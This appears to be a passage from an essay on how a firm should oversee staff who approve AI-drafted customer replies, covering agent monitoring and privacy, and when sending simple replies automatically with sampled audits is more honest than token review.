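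The same could happen with drafts. If managers rank agents by their edits, agents will make pointless ones. Ranking agents by time on the screen would in effect bring back the speed target.

Managers can get most of the benefit without watching individuals, by looking for problems in team figures and opening an agent's record only when a customer complains or an audit finds a wrong reply. The firm doesn't need webcams or keystroke logs. Agents should be able to see their own records and use them in their defence, and the firm should delete the records once the period for complaints and claims has passed. Because the records include workload, they also document the decisions of the managers who set it, which may make them more acceptable to staff.

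### When no review is the more honest choice

Sometimes a firm can't give its reviewers enough time, or finds by planting errors in drafts that they catch almost nothing. If it won't pay to fix this, it should stop presenting their approval clicks as review. Otherwise it misleads customers and leaves its agents to take the blame.

Suppose agents approve 900 simple drafts a day, such as parcel locations taken directly from the tracking system, and spend three seconds on each, or 45 minutes in total. The firm could instead send all 900 automatically, label them as AI replies, and have agents use the 45 minutes to check a random sample of 90 properly, at 30 seconds each. Customers would lose little, since three seconds is hardly enough for a check, and the firm could estimate how often its AI is wrong.

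This is reasonable only if an audit has already found errors to be rare, a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and customers can quickly reach a person. Messages about a parcel's location usually meet these conditions, but promises about refunds usually don't. If a firm can't afford to check those promises, it can have the AI link to the current returns policy instead.
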